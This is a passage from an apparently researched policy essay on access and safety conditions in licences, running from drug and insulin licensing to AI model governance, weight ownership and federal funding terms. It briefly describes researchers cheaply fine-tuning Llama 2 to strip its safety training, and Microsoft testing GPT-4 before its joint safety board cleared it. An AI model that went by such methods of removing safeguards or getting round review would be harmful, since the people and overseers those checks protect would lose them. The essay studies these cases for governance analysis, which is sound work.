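The pool has since grown, and between 2020 and 2025 it held licences for 44 products from 22 companies. Its sublicensees supplied about 62 billion doses in that period, according to Versaevel, Billette de Villemeur and Dequiedt (2026). Some patients would have received these drugs without the pool, so the total overstates its effect. The figures are much smaller for cancer. In 2025 generic manufacturers supplied three countries with 1.2 million capsules of the leukaemia drug nilotinib, enough to treat about 800 people for a year at the usual four capsules a day.

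### What funders obtained for their money

The Gates Foundation attaches "global access" terms to its grants and investments. Recipients must promptly share what they learn and make the resulting products available at affordable prices to the people who most need them in developing countries. The foundation often also takes a humanitarian licence, which lets it pass the technology to another supplier for those countries. When it buys shares in a company, it can usually require the company to buy them back if the company breaks the access terms.

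A meningitis A vaccine shows how a funder can make a price ceiling work. In 2001 the foundation gave $70 million to a project run by the health nonprofit PATH and the World Health Organization. African health officials had said they could not afford more than about 50 cents a dose. PATH licensed a production method developed by US government scientists, and the Serum Institute of India agreed to learn the method and sell the vaccine below that price. Vaccination campaigns began in 2010 and have reached more than 300 million people, and the disease has almost disappeared from the region. The partners had set the price before development, chosen a manufacturer that could accept it and taught that manufacturer the process.

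CEPI, a coalition founded in 2017 to fund vaccines against epidemic diseases, relies more on the return of rights. Under its public health licence, a developer agrees in advance that CEPI can have someone else finish or manufacture the vaccine if the developer cannot or will not do so. CEPI is not publicly known to have used this power, so it is unclear how quickly a replacement could start production.

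CEPI's influence also depends on how much of the project it pays for. In January 2020 it gave the American company Moderna about $1 million towards the first trial of its COVID-19 vaccine. The US government later committed about $2.5 billion to development and initial doses. Moderna did not agree to supply COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, until May 2021, and scheduled most of the doses for 2022. With such a small share of the funding, CEPI could hardly have demanded priority for poor countries.

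The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation paid about $150 million towards research at a company that became part of Vertex, in return for royalties. Its funding contracts also use "interruption licences", which give the foundation rights to a drug if the company stops developing it. The research led to Kalydeco, the first drug to treat an underlying cause of the disease, which US regulators approved in 2012. In 2014 the foundation sold its royalty rights for $3.3 billion, about 22 times what it had invested, and spent the proceeds on further research and patient care.

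Kalydeco cost about $300,000 a year in the United States, and the foundation had not negotiated a price limit. Its royalties rose with Vertex's sales, so it had the conflict of interest that Baker sees in government profit-sharing. The foundation got companies to work on a rare disease they had neglected, but patients in poorer countries often could not get the resulting drugs.

Oxford obtained an unusually strong price commitment for its COVID-19 vaccine. In early April 2020 it said it would normally offer pandemic technologies under nonexclusive, royalty-free licences, but it then gave AstraZeneca an exclusive licence to the vaccine. AstraZeneca promised to make no profit on the vaccine during the pandemic and to supply it to low- and middle-income countries at cost permanently. The company and its partners supplied about three billion doses, roughly two-thirds of them to low- and lower-middle-income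 countries.

The promise did not guarantee equal prices or steady supply. South Africa agreed to pay the Serum Institute, AstraZeneca's Indian partner, $5.25 a dose, more than twice what the European Union paid AstraZeneca. In March 2021 India restricted vaccine exports during a severe outbreak. COVAX had counted on the Serum Institute for much of its early supply, and many countries waited months for doses. AstraZeneca had arranged production in several countries, but the other factories could not quickly make up the shortfall.

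### Do access terms drive partners away?

The main objection to these clauses is that companies will refuse to sign, leaving patients with no product. Opponents often cite NIH's experience with price conditions. In 1989, after protests over the price of the HIV drug AZT, NIH began adding a clause to its cooperative research agreements between government laboratories and companies. The clause called for a "reasonable relationship" between a product's price, the public investment in it and the public's needs.

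NIH withdrew its reasonable-pricing clause in 1995, after its director, Harold Varmus, concluded that the clause had driven companies away without any compensating benefit to the public. The number of research agreements with companies rose several-fold within a few years, which supporters of the repeal treat as proof that he was right.

But in 1996 NIH introduced a simpler kind of agreement for transferring research materials, which accounted for most of the increase in agreements. The number of standard agreements changed much less. Investment in biotechnology was also recovering from a slump at the time. Some companies did tell NIH that the clause put them off, so it probably deterred a few. The figures cannot show how many, because there was no comparable group of agreements that kept the clause.

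The clause was also badly designed. It gave no formula for a reasonable price, so a company could not calculate what signing would cost it, and that uncertainty can worry investors. It did not clearly help patients either. Bristol-Myers Squibb accepted it in 1991 for the cancer drug Taxol, but critics still considered the drug overpriced.

How much profit a condition puts at risk probably matters more than whether a licence contains one. In the earlier worked example, a sole licensee that would earn 700 from a success had an expected profit of 40. If sales in poor countries account for 10 of the 700, giving them up reduces the expected profit to 38. But if a price ceiling in rich countries cuts the 700 by 250, the company expects to lose 10 and will not invest. This helps explain why 22 companies have licensed products to the Medicines Patent Pool, which mostly covers markets where they expected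 to earn little.

CEPI's experience suggests that companies resist broader terms. Its first access policy set detailed conditions on prices and intellectual property. Large vaccine companies objected, and in 2018 CEPI replaced the policy with a shorter, more flexible version, which MSF criticised as too weak. CEPI kept its partners, but nobody knows how many would have left if it had not changed the policy.

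Evidence from successful deals is biased in the opposite direction. AstraZeneca and the Serum Institute accepted strict price terms, but companies that rejected similar terms elsewhere rarely announced it. AstraZeneca also signed during an emergency, when governments were ready to pay for factories and order doses in advance. A licensor with an untested cancer drug could not offer a partner the same security.

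### NIH's access-planning policy

NIH has since returned to access conditions in a more flexible form. NIH (2025) requires companies that apply to license its own patents for drugs, vaccines or medical devices to submit an access plan. The policy covers exclusive and nonexclusive licences but excludes inventions that universities own, even if NIH paid for the research, so its reach is small. NIH signed only 38 commercial patent licences in 2024, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *NIH's Access Planning Policy for Patent Licenses*.

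In its access plan, a company must explain how it will make its product affordable, available, acceptable to patients and sustainable in supply, as far as is commercially reasonable. The plan must cover the US population and can include poorer countries where relevant. NIH suggests, but does not require, measures such as matching prices in other developed countries, keeping price increases below inflation, or cutting prices once sales pass a threshold. KEI's *The New NIH Intramural Research Program Access Planning Policy* counted 41 suggested measures in the original guidance and noted that the public had no chance to comment on a plan before NIH approved it.

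Campaigners had asked for firmer rules. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted every licence to reserve humanitarian rights and require the company to disclose its research costs. Gil Abinader, of Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute, proposed shorter exclusive periods that NIH would renew only if the company met certain conditions.

The approved plan becomes part of the licence, which gives NIH more power than a voluntary pledge would. If a company breaks its commitments and does not correct the problem, NIH can charge an extra royalty, narrow the licence, remove exclusivity or end the licence. But according to NIH's *FAQs*, companies can ask to change a plan at any time, or seek a waiver if planning would threaten the product. NIH expects waivers to be very rare. How strict the policy is will depend mostly on what officials accept in private negotiations.

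The policy has survived a change of administration. NIH issued it in January 2025, and in March NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) delayed its start. In July NIH replaced it with a lightly edited version that removed references to rescinded executive orders. NIH (2025) confirmed that the policy would apply from October 1, and the agency has since added it to its staff procedures. The instructions to applicants were still online in June 2026, and there is no public sign that NIH has granted the Bayh-Dole Coalition's request to withdraw the policy.

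Contreras (2025) considered it too early to tell whether the policy would make products more affordable. Outsiders may have to wait a long time to find out, because companies need not provide a public version of their plans until three months after a product wins approval. The number of licence applications could provide earlier evidence of whether the policy deters companies. NIH was still finding partners in May 2026, when KEI (2026) commented on a proposed exclusive licence for cancer cell therapies, but the prospective licensee may have applied before the policy took effect.

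### When the clauses worked

Permission to supply poor countries has helped most when other companies could already make the product and somebody was ready to pay for it. HIV pills met both conditions, since Indian manufacturers knew how to make them and international donors bought them in very large quantities. For drugs like these, a licensor should normally reserve the rights for poor countries from the start and license several suppliers to serve them. For vaccines and other complex biological products, new manufacturers also need materials, instructions and often the original developer's help.

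Price promises have worked when they were specific and the manufacturer could afford to keep them. The meningitis vaccine had a target price in cents per dose, while NIH's 1989 clause required only that prices be "reasonable". A price promise also needs a supply commitment, preferably with factories in more than one country.

There is much less evidence for the return of rights. A company may keep working because it could lose the project, or because it expects a profit. A funder that wants a usable remedy should identify a possible replacement and secure the necessary data and materials before the company fails.

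Access to an AI model would depend on similar practical arrangements. A nonexclusive licence for poor countries would achieve little unless a second organisation had the weights and enough computers to run them, and a promise of cheap hosted access would need a stated price and a minimum capacity. The University of Toronto's insulin licences of the 1920s went further by requiring manufacturers to meet product standards.

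## Whether safety conditions in licences hold

A safety condition can cost the licensee money every time it applies, and the people it protects are usually not parties to the contract. The University of Toronto nevertheless enforced one on insulin manufacturers for almost twenty years.

### Insulin and the Toronto committee

Before insulin, a child with diabetes rarely lived more than a year or two after diagnosis. In January 1922, Frederick Banting, Charles Best and their colleagues at Toronto successfully treated a patient with insulin extracted from animal pancreases. A weak batch of the extract left the patient untreated, and a strong one could lower blood sugar enough to kill. Michael Bliss recounts in *The Discovery of Insulin* (1982) that the Toronto team could not make it reliably, and for some weeks that spring could not make it at all.

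The researchers first wanted a patent only to stop anyone else from getting one. They told the university's president in April 1922 that anyone could then prepare the extract, but "no one could secure a profitable monopoly". The inventors soon gave up their rights for a dollar each, and the university's Insulin Committee took over the licensing. In *Patenting in the Public Interest* (2008), Maurice Cassier and Christiane Sinding examine how the committee used the patents to control quality as well as to prevent a monopoly.

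In May 1922 the committee gave the drug company Eli Lilly an exclusive US licence for one year, because the university could not produce enough insulin and Lilly could work out how to make it on a large scale. Other US manufacturers could get licences from 1923. Each licensee had to send samples of every batch to Toronto and wait for approval before selling it. The committee's laboratory measured a batch's strength by how far it lowered the blood sugar of rabbits.

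The committee's power came mainly from the patents, since no company could lawfully sell insulin in the United States without a licence and there was no other effective treatment. A patent binds even companies that never signed a licence, so a manufacturer could not avoid the testing by copying the published method. Because the committee tested insulin before sale, it did not have to discover a breach afterwards and prove it in court. After the first year it also had several licensees, so it could reject one company's batch without cutting off every patient.

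Lilly nearly weakened Toronto's position as licensor. During Lilly's year of exclusivity, its chemist George Walden found a much better way to purify insulin, and the company applied for its own patent. If Lilly had kept the method to itself, it could have dominated the market after its exclusivity ended. Toronto objected, and researchers in St. Louis had independently found much the same method. Other licensees could eventually use it too. A licensor can therefore lose control through a licensee's improvements even if it keeps the rights to the original invention.

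The manufacturers had their own reasons to accept testing. Doctors would not prescribe a product whose strength they could not trust, and a careless competitor could have discredited insulin as a whole. The case shows that a university could run such a system, but not how much the system improved quality.

The committee's authority lasted only as long as the patents. In December 1941, as the last important US patent was about to expire, Congress required the Food and Drug Administration to test and certify insulin batches. The agency did so until Congress repealed the requirement in 1997.

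### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a similar arrangement for AI models in 2021, a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) described how it worked in a submission to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. A model that crossed a capability threshold the companies had agreed on needed a review before it was first released or used in a further product. Staff prepared files for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of its own products. It cited GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, as one of several models that had gone through the joint process.

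But Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board cleared it. The test took place in 2022, months before the model's public release. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described it in the New Yorker in April 2026, drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), they found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach had been "kind of completely ignored".

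Microsoft at first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 but later confirmed that they had, so the breach is well established. The evidence about who at OpenAI knew of the tests, and when, comes mostly from people who had fallen out with the company's leadership.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her view that the model posed no great risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". When OpenAI's lawyers asked, she conceded that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company. According to TechCrunch, the test was one of the warning signs for OpenAI's nonprofit board, which briefly dismissed Altman in November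 2023.

The companies' contract is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft broke a term of its licence or only an agreed procedure. Either way, OpenAI was badly placed to stop it. Microsoft could run the model on its own computers without the board's approval for each use, whereas an insulin maker had to wait for Toronto's approval. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for nearly all its capital and computing power. No penalty is publicly known, and Microsoft launched a chatbot based on GPT-4 worldwide in February 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the safety board had learned of the Indian test from reports of Bing behaving strangely and did nothing to prevent the wider release. But Kokotajlo was partly repeating what colleagues had told him.

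The licensor may also want to avoid the review. AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* reports that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal team thought a new model did not need to go to the safety board. She said his statement was false. If she is right, both companies put the review process at risk. Each stood to gain from an early release, and the joint board had no member whose only interest was safety. Toronto's committee earned royalties from insulin, but it had no product of its own to launch.

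### DeepMind's attempt to bind Google

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010, tried to secure independent oversight when Google bought it in 2014. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to an account in the Economist's magazine 1843 that 9to5Google summarised. The agreement was meant to prevent Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind ever created. Nobody published the board's membership, but all three founders were rumoured to be on it. The founders also obtained a promise that Google would not use their technology for military purposes.

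A source told 1843 that this condition gave DeepMind solid legal backing, but it would apply in full only once AGI existed. The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had the same weakness. Until then, Google paid for the laboratory's large losses and decided what to do with its current research.

From 2015, as Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, DeepMind's founders sought more formal independence. They proposed, among other things, a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that Google had rejected the request and ended years of negotiation. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives became responsible for oversight.

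The press accounts of 2019 and 2021 do not establish whether Google would have received an exclusive licence to DeepMind's work if the two had separated. Such a licence would have been a natural compromise, since Google would have wanted something for its investment. It would also have given DeepMind, as licensor, a contract to enforce against Google. Instead Google remained the owner and could change its own rules. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter objecting to Google's military contracts.

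After the talks failed, DeepMind's influence over safety depended heavily on Hassabis's standing within Google. This was a real safeguard while he was chief executive, because he could delay a release or threaten to resign. But *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he gave up the post in August 2026, during a restructuring that followed model delays and prominent departures. His successor would have inherited a contractual right but may not have the same personal influence.

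### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Whereas Microsoft avoided a review it had agreed to, the US Department of Defense openly refused to accept Anthropic's limits. In July 2025 the department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models were soon running on classified networks. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

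Neither side gave way, and in early 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label exists in US law to keep suppliers that might sabotage government systems out of federal purchasing. The designation threatened Anthropic's business well beyond the original contract, because military contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The government relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law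 firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Besides its punitive argument, the government had a serious one, that an army cannot rely on a tool its supplier might change or switch off during an operation. Many people would also prefer elected officials, rather than company executives, to decide how the military may use a lawful technology. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do with data the government is already allowed to buy. It also said in court filings that it had no remote switch for models on the government's closed networks.

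If that is right, Anthropic had very little practical control to begin with, because it could not see or block what users on a classified network asked the model. Its limits there were promises it could not check. A licensor can make such limits more effective by keeping technical control, but technical control is what a military customer has most reason to object to.

The department also had alternatives. Within hours of the breakdown, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said its contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and that it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards. Critics questioned whether the wording went beyond existing law. Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of uses it opposed, but it could not prevent the Pentagon from pursuing those uses with another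 company's model.

### Use restrictions on downloadable models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can attach similar limits through a behavioural-use licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model except for listed purposes. The best known are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. An international group of researchers released the language model BLOOM under one in July 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion followed that August. The licences forbid uses such as exploiting children, spreading disinformation to harm others and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

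These licences spread quickly. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (2024), Daniel McDuff and colleagues counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories with responsible AI licences at the end of 2023. Many were probably modified copies of a few popular models, and the developers who modified them had to keep the original terms. The count therefore reflects the popularity of the original models more than the number of developers who chose the restrictions.

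The number also does not measure whether users comply. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used an early version to build a military chatbot. Meta called the use unauthorised but could do little else, because the researchers already had the weights. Within days it announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, so the condition now restricted which armies could use the model rather than prohibiting all military use.

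Technical safeguards in downloaded models are no more reliable. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model, by training it further on a small set of examples. The modified model rarely refused harmful requests. A licence could forbid such training, but the developer would have no way of knowing if it happened on someone else's computer.

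In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, doubt that courts would enforce the restrictions even against a user whom the developer had identified. Their first reason is that the developer may not own a copyright in the model. Open-source software licences work because programmers hold copyright in their code. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that someone who broke the conditions of such a licence could be infringing copyright, which allows the owner to seek a court order against further use. But US copyright protects works by human authors, and a computer calculates a model's weights automatically during training. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, users may not need the developer's permission.

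The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose a company downloads a model, accepts the terms and gives a copy to a second company that never sees the terms. The developer could sue the first company but may have no claim against the second. It would also struggle to show financial loss, because disinformation and fraud mainly harm other people. Henderson and Lemley add that federal copyright law may override contract terms that would recreate copyright where Congress has not granted it. When they wrote, developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sought damages or a court order.

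Henderson and Lemley see some benefit in this, because developers also use their terms to forbid customers from building competing models, and broad restrictions can discourage outsiders from testing a model for flaws. They would rather have legislators define and punish harmful uses. Such laws would bind everyone, including users of models whose licences contain no restrictions, but a licensor would have no protection until a legislature acted.

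Behavioural-use licences may still influence people who want to obey the rules. Large companies have lawyers who read licences, and a hospital or public agency would probably not knowingly break one. The licences have the least influence on the people most likely to do deliberate harm.

Developers that restrict how their models are used also compete with models that have fewer conditions, so a user who objects to the restrictions can often download a comparable model without them. DeepSeek listed prohibited uses in the licences for its earlier models but dropped the list for R1. OpenAI released its two open-weight models under the Apache licence, which has no such list.

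Many public funders face a further difficulty because they favour open licences on principle. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, examines how an AI system could meet the international standard for digital public goods. No AI system had yet obtained that status. In a foreword, officials of the Asian Development Bank warn that making training data and weights fully open could increase misuse and so defeat the purpose of the standard.

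### Enforcement through hosted access

A developer or cloud company that runs the service can stop a user without going to court. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services in September, after its own review found evidence that supported parts of the report.

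Microsoft enforced its terms against a government customer, but only after journalists reported that one of the customer's units was using its services for surveillance. Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from reading the customer's files, so it reviewed its own business records instead. The unit had reportedly moved its data elsewhere soon after the article appeared, so losing Microsoft's services may not have ended the surveillance.

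AI developers can often see more, because many monitor the requests sent to their models. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had detected hackers it linked to the Chinese state using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It closed their accounts and warned the victims, but a few of the intrusions had already succeeded. If the hackers had been using downloaded weights, they could have continued, and Anthropic might never have known.

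### Why some conditions held

The cases differ in who controlled the supply, what the licensor could inspect and where else the licensee could go.

| Case | Control of supply | Inspection | Licensee's alternatives | Response to a breach or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin makers | Toronto's patents covered every US manufacturer | Toronto tested each batch before sale | None | The committee could reject the batch |
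| Microsoft's GPT-4 test | Microsoft ran the model itself | The joint board relied on the companies' own files | Microsoft had no comparable model of its own | No publicly known penalty |
| Pentagon and Claude | Contested; Anthropic said it had no remote switch | Very little on classified networks | OpenAI and others | Anthropic refused to drop its limits and lost the customer |
| Israeli unit on Azure | Microsoft ran the service | Microsoft saw business records but not files | Other cloud companies | Microsoft disabled some services |
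| Chinese researchers and Llama | None after download | None | Other downloadable models | Meta objected publicly |

The Indian test is the most instructive failure because OpenAI did not make Microsoft comply, even though Microsoft had few alternatives to OpenAI's models. A licensor has leverage when the licensee needs its technology, but it can use that leverage only if it can survive without the licensee. OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers at least as much as Microsoft needed OpenAI's models.

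To make safety conditions hold, a licensor needs both inspection and a willingness to enforce. Suppose a licensee would gain $10 million by releasing a product without a required review. If the licensor has a one-in-five chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed $50 million to make the breach unprofitable on average. If the licensor is certain to find out, any penalty above $10 million is enough. Toronto made detection nearly certain by requiring approval in advance.

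The licensee also has to believe that the licensor will impose the penalty. If ending the licence would cost the licensee $60 million but cost the licensor $200 million in lost income, the licensee can reasonably expect the licensor to complain but not to end it. Smaller penalties, such as withholding the next model or suspending one product, may therefore deter more than a right to end the whole licence. The threat of termination is weakest against a sole licensee. The University of Toronto avoided this problem with insulin from 1923 by licensing several manufacturers.

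Toronto's test was also easier to apply, because a laboratory could measure the strength of a batch of insulin and a manufacturer that disputed the result could repeat the experiment. No single measurement shows whether an AI model is safe, and a model that passes its reviewers' tests may behave differently in use. This makes it easier for a licensee to argue that it has met a vague standard, or that the review does not apply to its product. A safety condition for AI therefore has to specify which models need review, which tests they must pass and who decides, before a launch date gives both parties a reason to disagree.

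## Which public and charitable rights reach an AI model

A licensor can attach safety or access conditions only to something it has the power to withhold. For insulin, that power came from a patent. A frontier model has several parts, and no single legal right covers all of them.

### The rights in each part of a model

| Part | Main protection under US law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Patent, or trade secret if the developer tells nobody | Abstract mathematics is not patentable, and a rival may discover a secret method independently |
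| Code | Copyright, and trade secret if unpublished | A rival can write its own code to do the same job |
| Training data | Contract and trade secret | Other people often own the copyright in the individual works |
| Weights | Trade secret and contract | Secrecy ends once the weights are public, and copyright is doubtful |
| Hosted service | Contract, backed by control of the computers | The contract binds only customers |

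Patents matter less in AI than in medicine. Google holds a US patent on dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but other laboratories use it widely. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable. A developer may also prefer to keep a valuable method secret, since patenting it would mean disclosing it.

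Henderson and Lemley pointed out that copyright in weights is uncertain because a computer calculates them. A developer could argue that its staff chose the data, network design and training settings, much as a photographer chooses a scene and a lens. But no engineer can predict the value of a single weight, whereas a photographer can foresee roughly what the picture will look like. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author, but it did not decide how much human guidance is enough because the applicant had named a machine as the only author. No US court is known to have ruled on copyright in weights, and a licensor would be unwise to rely on copyright alone.

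Trade secret law is a better fit. It protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It prohibits theft but allows competitors to develop the same thing themselves. The owner must also prove who was responsible for a theft. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI because it had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal its secrets (South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). xAI has appealed, arguing that the judge misapplied the law and discounted supporting allegations from former employees (MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026)).

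A public funder that wants access to weights therefore has to either require publication or take a confidential copy. Publication ends the developer's strongest legal right, while a confidential copy keeps the weights secret but gives the public access only through the government.

### What a federal funder would hold

The Bayh-Dole Act covers inventions that are or may be patentable. If a university develops a new training method with a federal grant, the method could be a subject invention, which would give the agency a licence for its own use and a march-in right. The model's weights are a product of the method, and the Act does not require the university to hand them over. March-in would let a competitor use the method, but the competitor would still have to collect data and pay for its own training run.

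A separate rule for grants, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Intangible property*, reaches further. A recipient can hold copyright in work it develops under a federal award, but the agency keeps a free and irrevocable right to use the work "for Federal purposes" and to authorise others to do so. The agency can also require the recipient to put the work in a public repository. Advocates of open access value the rule mainly for making research papers free to read. Authors Alliance's *Open Access and U.S. Federal Information Policy* (2024) calls it the Federal Purpose License. The Defense Department writes the same right into its grants, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Copyrights asserted in works developed or otherwise acquired under awards* requires.

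The licence applies only to work that is subject to copyright, so the doubt about whether weights qualify makes the government's rights uncertain too. But the same rule lets the government obtain, publish and use "data produced under a Federal award". An agency could argue that weights are data if they are not a copyrighted work. The recipient could answer that the provision is about research results and was never meant to cover a commercial product. The rule excludes trade secrets from "research data", but only in a paragraph about freedom-of-information requests, so both sides could use it to support their case.

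Even if the agency won that argument, it could authorise others to use the weights only for federal purposes. It could probably hire a contractor to run the model for the weather service. It would have a much weaker case for letting a competitor sell a general chatbot, although publishing the weights might have a similar effect.

When an agency buys research under a procurement contract instead of supporting it with a grant, the agency's rights depend largely on who paid for development. The Defense Department's standard terms for software work this way.

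| Who paid | What the department can normally do |
|---|---|
| The government alone | Use the software for any purpose and let anyone else use it |
| The government and the company | Use it for government purposes for five years, then for any purpose |
| The company alone | Use it internally under tight restrictions |
| The company, for a product it sells commercially | Whatever the company's ordinary licence allows |

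These terms predate large AI models and do not specify whether weights count as software, technical data or neither. The last row is probably the most important for frontier AI, because agencies mostly buy access to models that companies have already built. A right to use something does not guarantee that the agency will receive a copy. Standard clauses let agencies order additional data for a limited time after the work ends, but an agency that wants the weights would do better to list them as a deliverable in the contract.

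### A model trained partly on public computers

Suppose a nonprofit laboratory builds a model with $70 million from donors and $30 million worth of computing time on a federal supercomputer, then licenses the weights exclusively to one company. The government's rights in the model depend on how the laboratory obtained the computing time. The government does not automatically own 30% of the model.

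| How the laboratory obtained the time | What the government would probably hold |
|---|---|
| A research grant covered the final training run | Federal-purpose rights in the finished weights, if the grant rule covers weights at all |
| The supercomputer centre gave free time for open research | Whatever the user agreement provides, which usually includes publication of the results |
| The laboratory paid the full cost of confidential use | Few or no rights in the weights |
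| A grant covered only a later adaptation for medical research | Rights in the adaptation, but not in the original model |

In the first case, the company's licence would be exclusive against everyone except the government, because the laboratory cannot give away rights it does not have. The grant rule sets no minimum share of funding, so the government would have the same rights if it had paid $3 million towards that run.

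In the last case, the result also depends on how engineers adapt the model. They can change all its weights, which produces a complete new model, or leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a much smaller file that modifies the model's behaviour. An agency with rights only in the adapter could not run it without the original weights. A laboratory that wanted to stay free to license its model as it chose could use public money for experiments and adapters and private money for the main training run.

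### The Genesis Mission and other public programmes

The US government has started to write contract terms specifically for AI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order, directs the energy secretary to set clear policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets. The following March the Department of Energy offered research teams $293 million, according to its *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026).

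The U.S. Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), the draft contracts for those teams, define an "AI Artifact" to include a model's architecture, parameters and weights. But they mostly leave the research partners to divide the rights in these artifacts among themselves. The government's rights apply to the data a team delivers. Because the contracts define data as recorded information in any form, delivered weights probably qualify. Weights that a team never delivers would be harder for the government to obtain.

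The department offers two sets of data terms. Under the open version, the government can use delivered data for any purpose and let anyone else do the same. Under the proprietary version, the team can mark as protected the data it generates while building the model. The government can then use that data but cannot share it beyond its contractors for the number of years the department specifies. After that, the government has unlimited rights. If the department agreed to five years, the model might be obsolete before the public could gain access to it.

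A team must also make its model available to scientists through the American Science Cloud, a federal computing platform, before it is paid for that stage. It is unclear from the samples whether scientists would receive the weights or only use the model on the platform. Optional wording would also require the team to show that the model is interpretable, controllable and resistant to adversarial attack. This wording would give the department some leverage over safety, since it pays only after it accepts the work.

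The patent terms include march-in rights, but only for subject inventions. The terms on foreign manufacturing are stricter. If a team breaks its promise to make products substantially in the United States, the department can demand title to every subject invention from the project without compensation.

The proprietary terms also restrict foreign access. For two years after the project ends, a team needs approval to share confidential data or license its intellectual property to a foreign-controlled company, such as a French firm. Publishing under a free licence is exempt. This makes it easier to release a model openly than to license it selectively, even if its developer would prefer to choose who uses it.

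Other public programmes have obtained access by funding developers who already intended to publish. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science. That September, Swiss public universities released Apertus, a language model trained on a national supercomputer, with its weights, code and training methods. BLOOM, which came with behavioural-use restrictions, was also trained on a public supercomputer, in France. None of these was a frontier model, and no funder had to enforce its rights against a developer that wanted to keep the weights secret.

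### Who can enforce a charitable purpose

A charity's donors and beneficiaries do not normally receive a licence to its technology. They are protected instead by the charity's duty to use its assets for its stated purpose. This duty gave the public a potential claim on OpenAI's early work, which belonged to a nonprofit. In 2019, the nonprofit moved substantially all its intellectual property and all its employees to a new for-profit subsidiary, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. After that, the nonprofit's influence over the models depended mainly on its control of the subsidiary.

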